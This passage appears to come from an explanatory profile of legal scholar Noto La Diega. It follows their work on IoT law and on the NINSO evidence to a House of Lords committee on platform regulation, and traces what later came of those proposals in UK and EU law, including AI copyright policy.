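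The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have made it easier to claim against anyone whose fault led an AI system to cause harm, including businesses that use AI but do not make it. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's scoring software must therefore rely on data protection law, equality law or national rules on fault. This gap affects the personalised and automated treatment that worries Noto La Diega at least as much as it affects physical dangers such as exploding batteries.

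The data protection chapter, "The Internet of Loos", criticises "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for businesses that turn records of people's behaviour into predictions they can sell. Noto La Diega applies the idea to execution as well as prediction, using the example of Amazon's Alexa, since a device in the home can act on a guess about what someone will want, while a website can only make the guess. The chapter questions whether the GDPR can counter this kind of power, because the law gives rights mainly to individuals, who would have to use them against companies one at a time.

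The discussion of intellectual property returns to the subject of Noto La Diega's doctorate. Someone who bought a Nest thermostat owned the device but used its software under a licence. The manufacturer's rights in the software limited what the owner could do with the device, a form of control that the seller of an ordinary thermostat gives up.

Noto La Diega argues for readings of existing law that favour users, then ends by asking what to do when the law fails. They call for collective resistance to "smart" capitalism and for an open IoT that its users run together. Openness would help with bricking, since other people could maintain a device after its maker stopped supporting it. It is less clear who would pay for years of security updates, or who would be responsible for a faulty one. The new liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial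 activity. This protects volunteers, but anyone injured by a device that runs on their code would need to find a company to hold liable for building that code into a product.

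## What have they told lawmakers and regulators, and what came of it?

In 2018 Noto La Diega and five colleagues advised a House of Lords committee on how to regulate online platforms. A year later the committee made recommendations that resembled some of theirs, but it took a different approach to liability and credited them with a policy they had opposed. Noto La Diega has also contributed to public debates on AI and copyright, education and data protection.

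### The evidence to the House of Lords

The Lords Communications Committee opened its inquiry in March 2018, days after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. It asked nine questions, from whether the internet needed its own regulation to what Brexit would change, and received over 100 written submissions. One was from NINSO, the research group at Northumbria. Noto La Diega led the work with Ann Thanaraj of the University of Cumbria, and their co-authors were Claire Bessant, Cameron Giles, Hanna Kreitem and Rachel Allsopp, all of Northumbria.

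In *The Internet* (2018), Noto La Diega, Bessant and colleagues pointed out that several British regulators already covered parts of the internet, including data protection, streaming and advertising. They wanted the government to collect the existing rules and check them for consistency before writing new ones. They also doubted that one rule could suit both Facebook and the website of a village sports club. But they thought regulation essential "when it is industry practice to violate fundamental rights by contractual means", a concern also found in the earlier study of Nest's contracts.

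The NINSO authors' boldest proposal was to make a platform liable even for illegal posts it did not know about, if it had "the technical means and resources" to check that what happened on it was lawful. This liability would be balanced against freedom of expression. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive, which then applied in the UK, a platform that hosted users' posts was liable for illegal ones only if it knew about them and failed to remove them quickly, a system lawyers call "notice and takedown". Under the proposal, a large video site might have to answer for a pirated film that nobody had reported, while the sports club probably would not.

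They also argued that a platform that monitors its users should lose its immunity altogether, because a company that tracks people to sell advertising cannot claim not to have known what they were doing.

The argument is appealing, but while advertising data may show that someone wants running shoes, it does not show whether their post about a neighbour is false. The word "monitor" is also very broad. It covers scanning uploads for images of child abuse, which a platform would have a reason to stop doing if it meant losing its immunity. The authors warned against over-protecting interests such as copyright and wanted preventive measures to be a last resort, but a company that is liable for whatever it could have caught will tend to filter as much as it can.

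They wrote that platforms' moderation was often too effective against copyright infringement and not effective enough against terrorist content. Facebook promised to remove a photograph that someone had reported if the privacy law of that person's country required it, which is little help to people who don't know the law. They cited research in which 45 parents answered questions about protecting their family's privacy. Many believed they could already have posts about them deleted if they had not agreed to the posts. In practice, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, did not take up complaints against individuals who had posted in a personal capacity.

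The authors proposed an optional online dispute service, run by an independent third party, for users who disagreed with a platform's decision. Users could still go to court, but few can afford to sue a social media company. The authors also supported an ombudsman to mediate between children and platforms.

The evidence applied the disclosure argument from Noto La Diega's 2018 article to platforms, proposing that they should have to show the algorithm to a user's expert in confidential court proceedings. Because this only helps people who sue, the evidence also called for an independent body to audit algorithms frequently.

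They wanted privacy policies to open with a summary of what data a company collects, why, and who receives it. Videos and infographics could help, and the text should score 8 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, roughly the reading level of a 13-year-old. The scale is a crude test because it measures only the length of words and sentences, so a clause can pass and still leave readers unsure what they have given up.

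Clear terms are of limited use to someone whose only alternative is to leave the service, so the authors listed four other models. A company could collect only the data it needs to provide the service, collect more only with explicit consent, or pay people for their data. Under the fourth, users would either pay a premium to keep their data private or hand it over in exchange for a free service. The authors rejected this model because it "disadvantages the marginalised".

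### What the committee did with it

The committee published its report, the House of Lords' *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), in March 2019. A few weeks later, Northumbria University's *Law School advises House of Lords on Internet regulation* (2019) announced that the committee had cited the evidence 18 times, but the report cites that evidence in 11 footnotes. The higher figure probably comes from a search for the acronym "NINSO", which appears 18 times in the chapters and their notes. Such a search can count a single quotation twice, once in the text and once in its footnote.

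Eleven footnotes is still a good number for one submission among more than 100. But five of them support descriptions of a problem, such as the imbalance of power between platforms and users, and other witnesses described much the same problems. The remaining six concern the submission's recommendations.

The evidence and the House of Lords committee's recommendations overlap most clearly on readable terms. The committee quoted the passage on videos, infographics and reading level, then recommended a "plain English" statement of the most important terms, with infographics or video where appropriate. The recommendation follows the quotation so closely that the evidence probably influenced it. The committee had also heard a good objection from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, which said that long explanations go unread and short ones often leave out the details people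 care about.

The committee partly agreed about audits. It quoted the call for frequent independent audits but replied that auditing an algorithm's technical content is not always possible, since some algorithms change in ways their creators do not understand. It preferred to examine the decisions an algorithm produces. It recommended that the ICO carry out such audits where the risks were greatest and that people have a right to a statement of how algorithms profile them.

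The committee did not take up the proposal on disclosure in court. It reported that witnesses generally agreed that seeing the full code would not help users understand an algorithm. That is a reasonable point about ordinary users, but NINSO wanted the code to go to a user's expert, who might well understand it.

On liability, the House of Lords committee quoted the NINSO proposal at length, agreed that notice and takedown was inadequate, and said that the directive might need revision. But it feared that strict liability would lead platforms to delete lawful speech, because software could not identify illegal content accurately. For harmful content more broadly, it adopted an idea from Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust: platforms should owe their users a duty of care, as the owner of a theme park does to visitors. Ofcom,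 the communications regulator, would enforce this duty by acting against failures in a company's systems rather than against individual posts. The NINSO proposal would have left more to the courts, which would have dealt with unlawful posts case by case.

Two passages about NINSO in the committee's report appear to be mistakes. In the first, the committee wrote that the group had suggested giving users "the option to pay for a premium service which does not collect data". Noto La Diega and their colleagues had listed and rejected this model, but a reader of the report would conclude that they supported making privacy a paid extra. The committee's own recommendation, maximum privacy settings by default, was closer to what they had asked for.

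The other concerns the IoT. The committee attributed to NINSO a sentence warning that data protection standards could slip as more devices became connected, but the committee's footnote cites the Children's Media Foundation, and the sentence is not in the published version of NINSO's evidence. The only passage that links the group to Noto La Diega's own specialism therefore probably came from someone else.

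### The Digital Authority and the law that followed

The committee's most ambitious recommendation was a new Digital Authority to coordinate the regulators whose work involved the digital world. It would look for gaps between their powers, instruct them to deal with particular problems, and report to Parliament every three months. In Northumbria University's announcement, Noto La Diega called the recommendation commendable and hoped that NINSO's "evidence-based and holistic approach" would inform the new body. Noto La Diega also saw the group's influence in the committee's call for a holistic strategy.

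That influence is hard to establish. The NINSO authors were not alone in asking for a holistic approach, and they had not proposed a body like the Digital Authority. The House of Lords committee did not cite them in the chapter that sets out the Authority. It did cite the Information Commissioner, who had suggested a body to watch for emerging trends, and the think tank Doteveryone, which had proposed an "Office for Responsible Technology".

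The government never created the Digital Authority. In July 2020 Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum instead, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. The forum cannot direct its members, so if a privacy rule strengthens the largest companies, for example, the privacy and competition regulators have to settle the matter between themselves. The forum told the committee that a new authority would add another layer of coordination and might duplicate scarce staff and expertise.

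The committee was not persuaded, and in the House of Lords' *Digital regulation* (2021) it called the forum "a small step in the right direction" and recommended turning it into a statutory board with an independent chair. It was concerned that some regulators with relevant expertise were not members of the forum and that its members lacked a sufficiently rigorous way to resolve conflicts between them.

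The duty of care fared better, as the government put a version of it into the Online Safety Bill, with Ofcom as regulator and fines of up to 10% of a company's turnover. But in July 2021 the committee warned that the bill's rules on "legal but harmful" content threatened freedom of speech, as Computer Weekly (2021) reported. Ministers later dropped those rules for adults, and the bill became the Online Safety Act 2023.

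The Act partly fits the NINSO evidence. A platform's duties depend in part on its size and capacity, its terms must be clear, and Ofcom can require it to show how its algorithms work. But the Act did not abolish the immunity for hosting, and Ofcom does not rule on individual users' complaints.

EU law has come closer to several of the NINSO group's proposals, though there is no sign that the evidence played a part. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and users can take a disputed moderation decision to a certified body outside the courts. However, the EU went against the group's position on immunity by providing that a platform does not lose its protection merely because it searches in good faith for illegal content. None of this applies in the UK, which the group had said "cannot afford to have a fundamental divergence"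 from the EU on internet law.

Paying for privacy has since become a real option. In 2023 Meta began offering users in the EU a choice between paying for an ad-free subscription and being tracked for advertising. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in 2024 that large platforms would usually not obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. The ICO has been more accepting, and in 2025 it welcomed Meta's plan for a similar subscription in the UK. The regulators mainly considered whether consent was freely given, while NINSO's objection was about inequality, which a lower price only partly addresses.

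### AI, copyright and education

Noto La Diega also co-wrote the British and Irish Law Education and Technology Association's response when the UK Intellectual Property Office asked for views on AI in 2020. The main copyright questions included whether the law should protect works that a computer makes without a human author, as British law unusually does, and whether developers should need permission to train AI on other people's work.

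The government's reply in March 2021 settled neither question and promised further consultation on both. In 2022 ministers decided to keep the protection for computer-generated works and proposed letting anyone with lawful access to copyright works copy them for data analysis, including for commercial AI. They abandoned the copying proposal after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 they proposed a narrower version that let owners opt out, and it met similar opposition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the dispute unresolved and required ministers to assess the options and report back.

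Noto La Diega took part in the European Commission's expert group on AI and data in education, whose work led to ethical guidelines for teachers in October 2022. The guidelines are mostly questions for a school to ask before it uses an AI system, such as whether a teacher can step in while the system is running, whether it works equally well for all pupils, and who can see the data. They are not binding, and a teacher may have no way to check a supplier's answers. They came out a month before ChatGPT, so their examples are mainly tutoring programs and automated marking rather than pupils asking a chatbot to write an essay.

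Noto La Diega has also served as an external expert for the European Data Protection Board. In January 2026 they wrote a commentary for EUobserver, a Brussels news site, on the rules for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI.
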